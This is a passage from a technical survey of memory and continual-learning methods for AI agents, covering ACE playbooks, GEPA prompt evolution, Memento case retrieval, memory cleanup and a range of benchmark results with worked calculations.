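5. A cleaning step compares the entries' embeddings and removes near-duplicates, either after each update or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context.

When developers have practice tasks, ACE can go through them up to five times before deployment. After deployment, it uses the current playbook for each task and then updates the playbook.

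Because the curator writes only additions, it can't shorten the rest of the playbook by accident. If it makes a mistake, it adds a poor entry, which a person can find and delete. Writing a few entries also takes far fewer output tokens than rewriting the whole playbook. On a financial labelling task, adapting with ACE took 1.5 hours and $2.90 in tokens, compared with 18 hours and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

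The table shows results on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1. Each score averages four measures of task completion.

| Method | When it learns | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | never | 42.4% |
| Worked examples in the context | before the test | 46.0% |
| GEPA | before the test | 46.4% |
| ACE | before the test | 59.4% |
| ACE without correct answers | before the test | 57.2% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | during the test | 51.9% |
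| ACE, with practice beforehand | during the test | 59.5% |

ACE achieves most of its gain without the reflector. With no reflector and only one pass over the practice tasks, it scored 55.1%, a gain of 12.7 points out of the full 17. Adding the reflector raised the score to 56.8%, and repeated passes raised it to 59.4%.

ACE depends on feedback. In AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran. The financial labelling task gives no such signal, and when ACE adapted during that test without being given the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading lessons in the playbook.

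The cleaning step can also reintroduce model-written summaries. *Harness as a Language* (2026) used a prompt from ACE's public code that has a language model merge entries whose similarity reaches 0.7. Two entries about price units, one for electronics and one for the other groups, could easily be that similar, and a careless merge would lose the difference between them, though it would damage only the entries being merged.

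The curator can also lose detail. *Combee* (2026) found that when one curator call processed lessons from many attempts, it tended to keep generic entries, even though it was prompted to keep specific ones. To fix this, the system splits the lessons among several calls and then combines their results.

Memory can also lose information in a different way when several agents write to it at once. In one of Anthropic's tests, several agents summarized a set of contracts in a shared table and overwrote one another's work. A legal brief written from the table covered only 41 of the 57 facts it needed. The rebuilt memory gave each contract its own page, written by one agent and quoting the terms word for word, and contained all 57 facts, according to Lorica.

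An entry that is right for one kind of task can also be wrong for another. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for each group of tasks, for families of groups and for all tasks, and it moves a rule to a broader playbook only when evidence from several groups supports it. The conversion from cents belongs in the electronics playbook, because applying it to other prices would make them a hundred times too small.

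### Evolving the whole prompt

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, does rewrite the whole prompt. It protects against bad rewrites by testing each new version and keeping the old ones. Developers provide practice tasks in two sets, one for learning and one for scoring, and a limit on the number of attempts. GEPA then works as follows:

1. It starts a pool with the original prompt and scores that prompt on every task in the scoring set.
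2. It chooses a parent from the pool. For each scoring task, it finds the prompts with the highest score, and it drops any prompt that another one matches everywhere and beats somewhere. It picks among the rest at random, with chances proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the top score.
3. It runs the parent on a few learning tasks and collects the trajectories and any written feedback, such as error messages.
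4. A language model reads all this, diagnoses the problems and writes a new prompt. If the agent has several prompts for different components, GEPA changes one at a time.
5. It runs the new prompt on the same learning tasks. If the score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on the scoring set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the prompt.
6. It sometimes combines prompts for different components from two members of the pool.
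7. When the attempts run out, it returns the prompt with the highest average score.

Suppose that, of four scoring tasks, prompt A solves the first three, prompt B solves only the fourth, and prompt C solves the first two. GEPA drops C because A solves both of those tasks and a third. It then continues from A with probability 3/4 and from B with probability 1/4. A search that always continued from the prompt with the best average score would never return to B, which may contain the only instruction that solves the fourth task.

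Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, using the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts on each task.

| Task | GEPA's attempts | GEPA's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 6,438 | 19.0 points |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 678 | 2.7 points |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 6,858 | 13.7 points |
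| PUPA (delegating a request without exposing private details) | 2,157 | 5.2 points |

The GEPA paper's best-known figures, a lead of up to 20% and up to 35 times fewer attempts, come from different tasks. GEPA used 35 times fewer attempts on IFBench, where its lead was smallest, and a little under four times fewer on HotpotQA, where its lead was largest. In a later version of the paper, which covers six tasks, the average lead is 6%. All of these tasks are much shorter than a 30-turn attempt at a software problem, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks.

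ACE's lead over GEPA on AppWorld was measured by ACE's developers, Zhang and colleagues, who ran GEPA with the settings provided in its public software. ACE used 357 attempts to adapt and GEPA used 1,434. Zhang and colleagues argue that GEPA's tendency to produce short prompts leaves out details that agents need, such as how to call a particular tool. But they accept that tasks like HotpotQA often benefit more from a few high-level instructions than from a long playbook.

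### Finding the right entry

ACE and GEPA avoid retrieval by putting everything in the context, which works while the memory is small. ACE's longer playbook was also affordable in a test with GPT-5.1 because 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache, but the playbook no longer changed during that evaluation. An agent that updates the playbook's counters after every task would lose some of the caching discount.

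An agent with a larger memory has to select which entries to load into its context, and the timing of that selection matters. Lorica reports that one agent in Continual-ARC had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but its software chose six memory entries before it received the puzzle. The right rule reached the context on 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle came back and a rule for it existed.

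At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of `MEMORY.md`, an index of what the agent knows and where to find it. The agent can open the detailed notes once it understands the task. A short index also helps because Claude follows long instruction files less reliably.

Anthropic tested a more elaborate index on about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Agents based on Opus 5 wrote a wiki of linked pages over 128 sessions, merging duplicate pages and checking the wiki's statements against the files. On 25 questions, an agent with only the wiki met 48% of the grading criteria, an agent with only search met 53%, and an agent with both met 61%. The agent with both also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than the one with only search.

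The wiki helps most when an answer is spread over several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed several files, an agent with a wiki met 87% of the criteria, compared with 73% for an agent with search. In another legal task, where single files often contained the answers, the wiki gave no clear advantage. In a third, the wiki grew to 203 KB from 115 KB of documents, so it did not condense them.

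All these methods choose entries for their relevance, and a relevant entry may still be useless. Memento, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from results which entries to choose. It stores cases, each consisting of a past task, the plan the agent followed and the reward, and it includes failures as well as successes. Each new task goes through five stages:

1. A small neural network *Q* looks at the new task *s* and each candidate case *c*, and estimates *Q*(*s*, *c*), the probability that the agent will succeed if it reads that case.
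2. The software puts the cases with the highest estimates in the planner's context, marked as successes or failures. Four cases worked best in the researchers' tests.
3. The planner, a language model, breaks the task into steps. A second model carries them out with tools and returns the results, and the planner revises the plan until it has an answer.
4. A grader gives the answer a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and the software saves the task, the plan and the reward as a new case.
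5. The software trains *Q* to reduce the loss −[*r* log *Q*(*s*, *c*) + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *Q*(*s*, *c*))] for the cases it retrieved.

If *Q* estimates an 80% chance of success with a case, the loss is 0.22 when the agent succeeds and 1.61 when it fails. After a failure, training lowers the estimate for that case on similar tasks. The language models' weights stay fixed, and the only network trained is small enough to update with little compute.

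Memento gives every retrieved case the same reward, even if only one of the four mattered. GRPO has the same credit problem with actions, and both methods rely on many attempts to average it out.

Memento answered 87.9% of validation questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its case memory added between 4.7 and 9.6 percentage points on question sets other than the ones its cases came from. In repeated practice on one set of questions, learned selection of cases was only about a point better than choosing them by similarity, so an owner with few attempts can reasonably start with similarity.

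### Correcting and deleting

Old entries become harmful when the facts change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which every stored fact had reversed. An agent that only appended new memories and one that replaced earlier entries with the latest both scored 0.21, below the 0.31 of an agent with no memory. An agent that retired stale entries scored 0.95.

ACE's counters don't solve this by themselves because, as with SSO's running totals, an entry that helped often before the change keeps a good score long after it.

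In May 2026 Anthropic launched dreaming, a scheduled process that runs between sessions. It reviews an agent's past sessions and memory, extracts patterns and curates what the agent keeps (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The review can check a note against the record of what happened, which the agent rarely does while working.

In the Pokémon experiment, Claude had noted that a landmark was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west. This led it to believe it had already crossed the mountain, so it walked off a one-way ledge and ended up back on the earlier route. It did this three times and never reached the next city. The researchers then ran a dreaming session on the same folder, in which Claude compared the note with the session record and corrected it. In the new run, it went through the mountain to the city. This is a single case, but it shows why the raw trajectories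 are worth keeping even when the agent normally reads only the notes, since Claude needed them to check the note.

Reviews can also damage entries, because they rewrite them. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping the earlier version of each entry and a link to the trajectory it came from. For the cents note, that link leads to the failed query and the correct answer.

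### Finding the fault in the logs

When an agent repeats a mistake despite having stored a lesson about it, the logs can show where the lesson was lost. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes four checks in order: whether the entry still exists, whether the agent could reach it, whether the agent used it, and whether using it changed the result. To run these checks, the software has to record which entries it loaded for each attempt, which ones the agent used, the outcome, and the size of the memory after each update.

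ACE produces some of this automatically. In the ACE prompt that *AgentStream* (2026) reproduces, the agent sees each entry's identifier and counts and must mention the identifier whenever the entry influences a decision.

| Fault | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| A summary lost detail | The memory shrinks sharply in one update, or a column name or number disappears from an entry. Success falls on the tasks that follow. |
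| An entry is stale | The entry has many early successes and a run of failures after a certain date. The agent's queries run without errors but return wrong answers. |
| Entries are near-duplicates | The memory grows while success stays flat. Entries with almost the same text load together, and each has only a small count. |
| The agent never retrieves a useful entry | The entry exists, but its identifier is missing from the attempts that needed it. The agent repeats exploratory queries it has run before. |
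| The agent imitates a weak trajectory | The order of actions closely follows a stored attempt, including its redundant steps, even though the new task differs. |

These signs can mislead. In Continual-ARC, the agent solved 52% of the 46 puzzles for which retrieval returned a memory naming the puzzle, and 81% of the other 129, according to *Told what to keep, they keep it*. The memories may have distracted the agent, or it may have written more notes about the puzzles it found hard. An agent's own report of which entry it used is also unreliable, as SSO's 68% to 71% accuracy showed. It is more reliable to run the same tasks several times each with and without the entry.

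## Testing whether experience helps on new tasks

Comparing an agent with and without its stored experience gives different results depending on the test tasks. If the database agent gets the question about verified purchases again, it only needs its old answer. For a new question about electronics reviews, it needs the names of the table and the column. In another company's database those names are useless, and only general habits can help, such as checking the unit of a price column before averaging it. Developers have reported improvement in each of these cases as learning, but success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

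### Retries, new tasks and new environments

*CLIN* (2023) reports separately how much its agent gained from earlier experience and from practice in ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science tasks. Experience from elsewhere raised the agent's score by 4 points in a new environment and by 13 points on a new task, before it had practised there. Practising while updating its memory added another 17 points in the new environment and 7 on the new task. Judging by the final score alone would therefore overstate the benefit of earlier experience in the new environment, at 21 points instead of 4. Skill Set Optimization scored much lower on new variants of its tasks than on repeated ones.

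Success rates can also rise with retries through luck. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in two tries 75% of the time, even if it remembers nothing. A fair test of retries therefore gives the agent without memory the same number of tries.

If an agent serves one database, its owner mostly needs to know how well it answers new questions about that database, because users keep asking about the same tables but rarely repeat a question word for word. An owner who sends the agent to a new customer every week needs the result for new environments, which is usually the smallest of the three.

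### Setting up the comparison

The tasks in a test have to share something the agent can learn from one and use in the next. Asawa and colleagues accepted a set of tasks for Continual Learning Bench only if it met three conditions. The agent had to start well below the best possible score, the tasks had to share structure that no model could know from its training, and the feedback on early tasks had to reveal that structure. Two or three experts in each field then checked that the work was realistic and that a person would improve at it. The conditions ruled out combining questions from existing benchmarks, whose designers make the questions as independent as possible.

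*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks built so that earlier solutions, evidence or workflows were useful in later tasks with ordinary sequences without this guarantee. The difference between good and bad memory designs was clearer on the constructed sequences than on the ordinary ones, where it barely showed. An agent that doesn't improve on unrelated tasks may therefore have had nothing useful to learn from the earlier ones.

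Question order also matters, because an agent that happens to get the most informative question first will look like a better learner. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times on every set of tasks, generally shuffling the questions within each stage, and averaged the results.

The grader needs to score the agent's answer to each task before the software adds the feedback to memory. Otherwise the agent could read the correct answer in its notes before answering. After the last task, the tester can freeze the memory and start each new task from that saved state, so that nothing the agent learns on one test question helps it with another. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) follow this procedure and run each test four times to average out the model's randomness.

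The last requirement is a stateless baseline, in which the same agent does the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, tests can confuse the effect of memory with that of a larger context or extra computation, so the baseline should get the same number of turns and tokens as the agent with memory.

A memory system that beats the stateless baseline may still not be worth adding. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of agent software and memory across ten models, and every kind of memory beat having none. But in 11 of 50 cases, adding a separate memory system gave a lower score than the agent's built-in memory alone. A useful test therefore also compares any new system with the simplest memory available.

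A final score also can't show how experience helped. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies agents that run machine learning experiments and records how earlier work affects an agent's starting solution, exploration and final result. An agent with good notes might start from a better solution but then explore less, and the two effects could cancel out in the final score.

### Normalised gain

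Gain is the agent's average reward with experience minus its average reward as a stateless baseline. Since an agent that starts near the maximum has little room to improve, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room available:

normalised gain = (with experience − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Suppose the maximum reward is 0.90. An agent that scores 0.50 with experience and 0.30 without it has a normalised gain of 0.20/0.60, or 33%. An agent that scores 0.70 with experience and 0.68 without it has a normalised gain of 0.02/0.22, or 9%. The second agent learned less but is the better one to deploy today, so an evaluation has to report reward alongside gain.

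On the database questions, GPT-5.4 scored 13.9 out of 40 points with its history and 5.5 without it, a normalised gain of 24%. No agent could reach 100%, because the maximum score assumes correct answers without any queries. If every question needs at least one query, the best possible total is 37.3 points, which would give GPT-5.4 a normalised gain of 92%.

The measure becomes unstable when the stateless score is close to the maximum. With a maximum of 0.90, a rise from 0.88 to 0.89 counts as 50% of the possible gain, though it could easily be due to chance.

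Gain can also be large because the baseline is poor. In the disease studies in Continual Learning Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems (+0.80) but the lowest reward (−0.78). Without experience, it scored −1.58, while the same model scored +0.58 without experience in a version of the software that had no notepad, so the notes mostly made up for a bad start.

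### Continual Learning Bench

Continual Learning Bench has six sets of tasks, and in most of them something changes along the way.

| Tasks | Length | What the agent can discover | What changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, column names and units | The designers migrate the database after question 20 | Share of the query budget saved |
| Software bugs | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the code is and how to run the tests | The project, after nine bugs | Share of the 40 allowed steps saved |
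| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | All the transmitters, including silent ones | More transmitters become active | Overlap between the reported and true occupied spectrum |
| Disease studies | 20 reports on five studies | Patient traits that predict survival | Each study records different variables on a biased sample | Improvement over reporting the study's average |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent, four times | Average winnings |
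| Sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of prices | Which shop's data the agent can see | Accuracy of 75 forecasts |

Radio monitoring is the clearest example of what gain measures. Without experience, nearly every system scored about 19.8 out of 90, because an agent that sees only the current scan can't know about transmitters that are silent during it. GPT-5.4 with its full history scored 46.2. ACE still scored 19.8 with experience, so its playbook didn't help.

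Asawa and colleagues tested six ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest keeps every question, action and result in the context until the context window is full. The notepad method has the model rewrite its notes as it works. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones. ACE updates its playbook after every task. Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, each ran as one long conversation, which the software shortens when it grows too long.

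The table gives the results from June 2026, averaged over the six sets of tasks. A reward of zero equals the score of GPT-5.4 without experience, so a system with a negative reward did worse than that even with experience. The cost is for one run through all six sets.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30.4 |
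| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
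| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15.2 |

Keeping the full history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the largest gain, 25.4% at $30.4 per run, while ACE gained 8.6% at $62.8. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than purpose-built memory systems. That is true of ACE and the notepad, but the comparison is closer for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history in both gain and price, and on the database questions it gained 12.9 points while the full history gained 8.3.

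The ranking at the top is also uncertain. The researchers ran each stateless baseline only once, so the margins of error don't account for chance variation in that run. In poker, GPT-5.4's total winnings without experience ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds (the standard forced bet), depending on the software around it.

The sequences have between 12 and 120 tasks, so much of the history fits in the context. This gives a full history an advantage that it would lose in a deployment with thousands of questions. Newer Claude models also write much better notes than Sonnet 4.6, so they may do better with a notepad.

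Gains varied widely between tasks. Learning was clearest in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, while the leading system learned almost nothing in poker, software bugs and the disease studies. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains of 100 linked subtasks each, working through tasks in sequence also generally helps, but the size of the gain varies greatly by model and domain. The average gain over several domains is therefore a poor predictor of the gain in any one of them.

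### Reusing old lessons and adapting to new ones

Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain into two parts. Each sequence consists of stages, such as the questions before and after the database migration. On the first task of a stage, the agent has no feedback about that stage yet, so any gain has to come from reusing older experience. On later tasks, it can also adapt to what it has just seen. If *f* is the share of tasks that come first in a stage,

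reuse = *f* × (average gain on first tasks) / (maximum − stateless)

adaptation = (1 − *f*) × (average gain on later tasks) / (maximum − stateless)

Reuse and adaptation add up to the normalised gain. Suppose a database agent's stateless average is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. Only two of the 40 questions come first in a stage, so *f* is 0.05. If the agent gains 0.4 on those two questions and 0.2 on the other 38, reuse is 2.2% and adaptation is 21.1%. The agent gains twice as much on the first questions, but reuse is only about a tenth of adaptation because so few questions count towards it. One of the two is also the very first question, when the agent has no experience to reuse. The average gain on first tasks, before multiplying by *f*, is a better guide to how well an agent reuses its lessons.

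Subject to that caution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad relied on reuse more than any other system. Claude Code and Sonnet with its full history mostly adapted within a stage, while ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no reuse.

Both abilities can fail. One agent in the sales task received a single score of 0.945 for 75 forecasts and decided that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York. It changed its forecast to about 230 every year. The next score was 0.936, so it decided that it had predicted too few, and forecast growth of 16% a year, from 321 frames to 580. The agent couldn't tell from one score which of the 75 forecasts was wrong, so this is also a failure of credit assignment.

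In the disease studies, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. By the 15th report, three earlier studies had recorded the variables that defined 28 of the groups, but the current study had not. The agent concluded that those 28 groups didn't apply and gave them all the same estimate, although its notes contained evidence it could have used. It earned a reward of 0.005, about the same as reporting the study's average.

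### What Continual Learning Exam measures

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests longer professional work. It has 120 tasks from 89 occupations, and each task is a series of five assignments, called levels. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes in the newer version, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and then writes a notice for customers.

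An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. It passes a level only if its work meets every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. A language model agent grades the work and agreed with human graders on 96.9% of items. But a grader that wrongly failed 1% of good items would reject about a quarter of flawless submissions on a 27-item checklist.

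The designers ran 17 combinations of models and agent software, always with the weights frozen and the tasks in the same order. The software could keep notes and skills from one task to the next. In the first trial, the agent submitted its work for each level once and got no explanation if it failed. In the second trial, a failed submission returned the general category of the problem, and the agent could revise and resubmit its work.

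Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 had the best result in both trials, passing 42.2% of the 600 levels in the first and 47.7% in the second. In the second trial, it passed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement between trials was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved most, from 27.0% to 40.2%, while its cost rose from $221 to $506.

The second trial measures the combined value of a hint and another try at the same work. The agent keeps its notes between tasks in both trials, so the results don't separate memory from ability, and the 47.7% could come almost entirely from what Opus 5 could already do. *Continual Learning Exam* makes the same point and describes the missing test, a run that resets the agent's knowledge before each task and keeps everything else the same.

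Other figures in the results could have explanations besides learning. In the second trial, the median share of tasks that passed level 2 after passing level 1 was 55%, and the median share that passed level 5 after passing level 4 was 80%. The agents may have been using what they learned in earlier levels, but the tasks that reached level 5 were mostly the ones they found easiest, and the typical system had only 14 tasks left by then. With the same six models, the agent program Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of levels on average and another program, OpenClaw, passed 16.8%, but the difference could come from their tools or instructions as well as their memory.

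### Remembering a puzzle and solving a new one

Continual-ARC separates what an agent remembers from what it can apply to new tasks. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Demonstrations and wrong answers count against a budget of 16 per puzzle, and an unsolved puzzle uses all of it.

The sequence has 25 puzzles, and each appears eight times with a different grid, often after a long break. Remembering an earlier answer is therefore useless, but remembering the rule saves the whole cost of working it out. Lenton and colleagues compare each agent with a version whose memory they wipe before every puzzle, and with a perfect memory that pays for a puzzle only the first time it appears. If *U* is the average share of the budget that an agent uses,

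share learned = (*U* with wiped memory − *U* with experience) / (*U* with wiped memory − *U* with perfect memory)

Suppose the agent with wiped memory uses 40% of its budget on every puzzle. An agent with perfect memory would use that much only on the 25 first appearances out of 200 puzzles, and nothing on repeats, for an average of 5%. An agent that averages 30% has saved 10 of the 35 percentage points that memory could save, or 29%. Unlike the maximum for the database questions, this 35-point maximum allows for the budget needed to learn things in the first place.

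After the sequence, the researchers froze each agent's memory and tested the agent on new grids for the 25 known puzzles and, separately, on 100 puzzles it had never seen. The table shows how much of its spending each set-up saved with GLM-5.3 Flash.

| What the agent keeps | Known puzzles, new grids | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations it has paid for, replayed automatically | 44% | −2% |
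| Its own notes, with the agent software as shipped | 25% | 0% |
| Its own notes, with expert instructions to save and reuse a tested program per puzzle | 74% | 7% |
| Programs that the surrounding software tests and reruns | 81% | 5% |

Until an expert told it what to store, the agent software in the middle rows saved less than replaying old demonstrations did. A simple cache is therefore a useful second baseline, alongside the agent's stateless version. A program that only stores what it has already bought does better than an agent that beats its stateless version by 25%, so a gain of that size may not show that the agent is learning.

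None of the savings on new puzzles was distinguishable from zero. The known and new puzzles use the same building blocks, so an agent could have learned something general. Of all the methods tested, only training a model's weights measurably improved results on new puzzles. The evidence covers mostly small models on the easiest of three versions of the benchmark, and abstract puzzles may not represent work such as answering database questions. But Shu and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding, research and reasoning. When later tasks didn't clearly build on earlier ones, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse.

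### When old experience hurts

In Continual Learning Bench, 16 of the 72 combinations of a system and a set of tasks had a negative gain. The largest loss was in poker, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds over 120 hands without experience and 115 with its notepad. The opponent changes four times without warning, so a note that one opponent always calls large bets hurts when the next folds everything except strong hands. All 16 losses were in poker, software bugs and the disease studies, while every system gained on the database questions, the sales forecasts and the radio scans.

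Hu and colleagues measured in more detail how experience from one kind of task affects another. They score the agent on separate test tasks. If A is the first kind of task it learns and B the second,

forward transfer = success on B after learning A, then B − success on B after learning only B

backward transfer = success on A after learning A, then B − success on A after learning only A

Negative forward transfer means old experience hurt performance on the new task, and negative backward transfer means new experience caused forgetting. The earlier figures from this study, 71.0% and 80.5% on cleaning tasks in ALFWorld, give a forward transfer of −9.5 points.

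Those agents stored whole trajectories. The researchers also tested short insights that a language model wrote from the trajectories, and they added tests on BabyAI, where an agent follows simple instructions in a grid of rooms. They tried having the agent save all the insights from one task as a bundle, save each insight separately, or save them separately and search them again while working.

| Environment | What the agent stores | Success after learning B only | Success after learning A, then B | Forward transfer |
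|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (54% with no memory) | Trajectories | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| | Insights in bundles | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| | Separate insights | 55.0% | 53.0% | −2.0 |
| | Separate insights, repeated search | 79.5% | 78.0% | −1.5 |
| BabyAI (49% with no memory) | Trajectories | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
| | Insights in bundles | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |
| | Separate insights | 32.0% | 47.0% | +15.0 |
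| | Separate insights, repeated search | 48.0% | 45.5% | −2.5 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that abstract insights transfer more safely than trajectories. The transfer scores support this, but they are a poor guide to which memory to use. In ALFWorld, agents with trajectories and agents with bundled insights finished with almost the same success rates, 71.0% and 72.0%. The insights had more positive transfer mainly because they had helped less with the cleaning tasks on their own. The agent with the highest transfer score in the table, +15.0, still did slightly worse than one with no memory. The most successful agent in ALFWorld after both kinds of task, at 78.0%, had slightly negative transfer.

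An agent can also have a negative transfer score and still do better than it would without memory. Even with misleading trajectories from the simpler tasks, the ALFWorld agent succeeded on 71.0% of cleaning tasks, compared with 54% without memory. In BabyAI, trajectories lowered success from 49% without memory to 46.0%, but each test set has only 100 tasks, so the three-point gap may be due to chance.

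The harm was greatest on the tasks that the agent couldn't already do. In ALFWorld, the agent without memory solved 54 of the 100 cleaning tasks. Adding the older trajectories raised success on those 54 by 4.6 points and lowered it on the other 46 by 26.1 points, for an overall drop of 9.5 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent can ignore poor advice on a task it knows how to do, but depends on the advice when it doesn't know how. An owner can look for the same pattern by splitting test results by whether the agent without memory solved each task.

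When the agent learned the harder kind of task first, old trajectories did little or no harm, and in BabyAI they raised success from 64.0% to 71.0%. Learning BabyAI's second kind of task also changed success on the first, which rose by 3.5 points when the agent stored bundled insights and fell by 4.0 points when it stored trajectories.

Restricting which memories an agent can retrieve reduces this kind of harm. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 rounds of code repair in which families of similar bugs kept coming back. The software tested each new skill before saving it. Average performance was 0.816 when agents could retrieve only skills from the same family as the current bug, and 0.713 when they could retrieve every skill.

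The agents had the same skills in both cases, so all of the difference came from retrieval. In 27 further comparisons with random task orders, family-only retrieval beat shared memory by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. Shared memory was therefore slightly worse on average than not learning. Family-only retrieval requires software that can identify a task's family, which is easy when the owner labels the tasks and harder when users write free-form requests.

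Outdated experience can hurt even when it comes from the right family of tasks. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows an agent that learns the rules of unfamiliar games and keeps everything it knows in a folder. Stale entries in the folder made the agent worse at later tasks until it corrected them. The agent also tended to keep a rule but delete the script that had established it, which would make the rule harder to recheck after a change.

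The database migration shows why an agent may not notice that its notes are out of date. The designers add a column for verified purchases to the office products reviews but fill in only 70% of the rows. An agent that switches to this column gets counts that are too low and no error message. They also add `_legacy` to one table's name and delete some of its rows, so an agent that finds the renamed table gets an incomplete answer. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

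An owner who expects such changes can test whether the old memory still helps by running two copies of the agent after the migration, one with its old memory and one that starts with an empty memory. If the copy that started empty scores higher over the next few questions, the old notes hurt more than they help. If it scores higher on some kinds of question and lower on others, only some of the notes are out of date, and the owner can find them by looking at the questions on which that copy did better.

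## Choosing between context and weights

Two controlled comparisons from 2026 seem to give opposite advice. Mirtaheri and colleagues found in November that an agent gained much more from keeping its past attempts in the context than from training on them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a July study led from UC Berkeley, concluded that methods that only edit the prompt are insufficient in most of the situations tested. The two groups used models of similar size, but they tested different kinds of change and put very different things in the context.

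### Keeping past attempts or training on them

Mirtaheri and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B tasks in four environments: fixing bugs in the Python library xarray, managing files through AppWorld's simulated apps, taking measurements in ScienceWorld, and repairing faulty queries on one financial database from the BIRD-Critic benchmark. They put each set of tasks in five different orders. The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each task, learned from them, and then made 16 more. Only the first 16 counted towards its score, so the score depends on what the agent had learned from earlier tasks.

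The software stored experience in a deliberately simple way, pasting past attempts into the context word for word, with the environment's replies and the final feedback, up to a limit of 75,776 tokens. No model summarized or searched them. The researchers compared two rules for adding attempts: the best one from each round, even if it had failed, or at most one successful attempt per task. They also compared deleting the oldest attempts at the limit with adding no new ones. Adding only successes and stopping at the limit worked best.

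The table shows success rates for that combination, with and without GRPO.

| Environment | Tasks | No adaptation | GRPO alone | History alone | History and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray bugs | 22 | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| AppWorld files | 21 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| ScienceWorld measurements | 22 | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Financial database | 44 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
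| Mean of the four | | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

GRPO alone beat the untrained agent in 19 of the 20 pairings of environment and order, but its average gain was smaller than the gain from any of the four ways of keeping history. Adding GRPO to the best history raised the mean by only 2.2 points, and each mean had a standard error of about one point. The case for combining them is stronger with the weakest history setting, which included failed attempts and stopped adding entries when full. GRPO raised that setting's mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and helped in all 20 pairings. It also added 6.4 points to history on 32 bugs in the scikit-learn library and 4.3 points on 64 tasks with a toxicology database, though those tests used only one order.

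On the financial database, GRPO alone and history effectively tied, at 33.1% and 32.7%. This environment had twice as many tasks as the others, so GRPO made more updates there. History also helped less than it did in the others. When the software included failed attempts in the history, the agent did no better than it did without any history.

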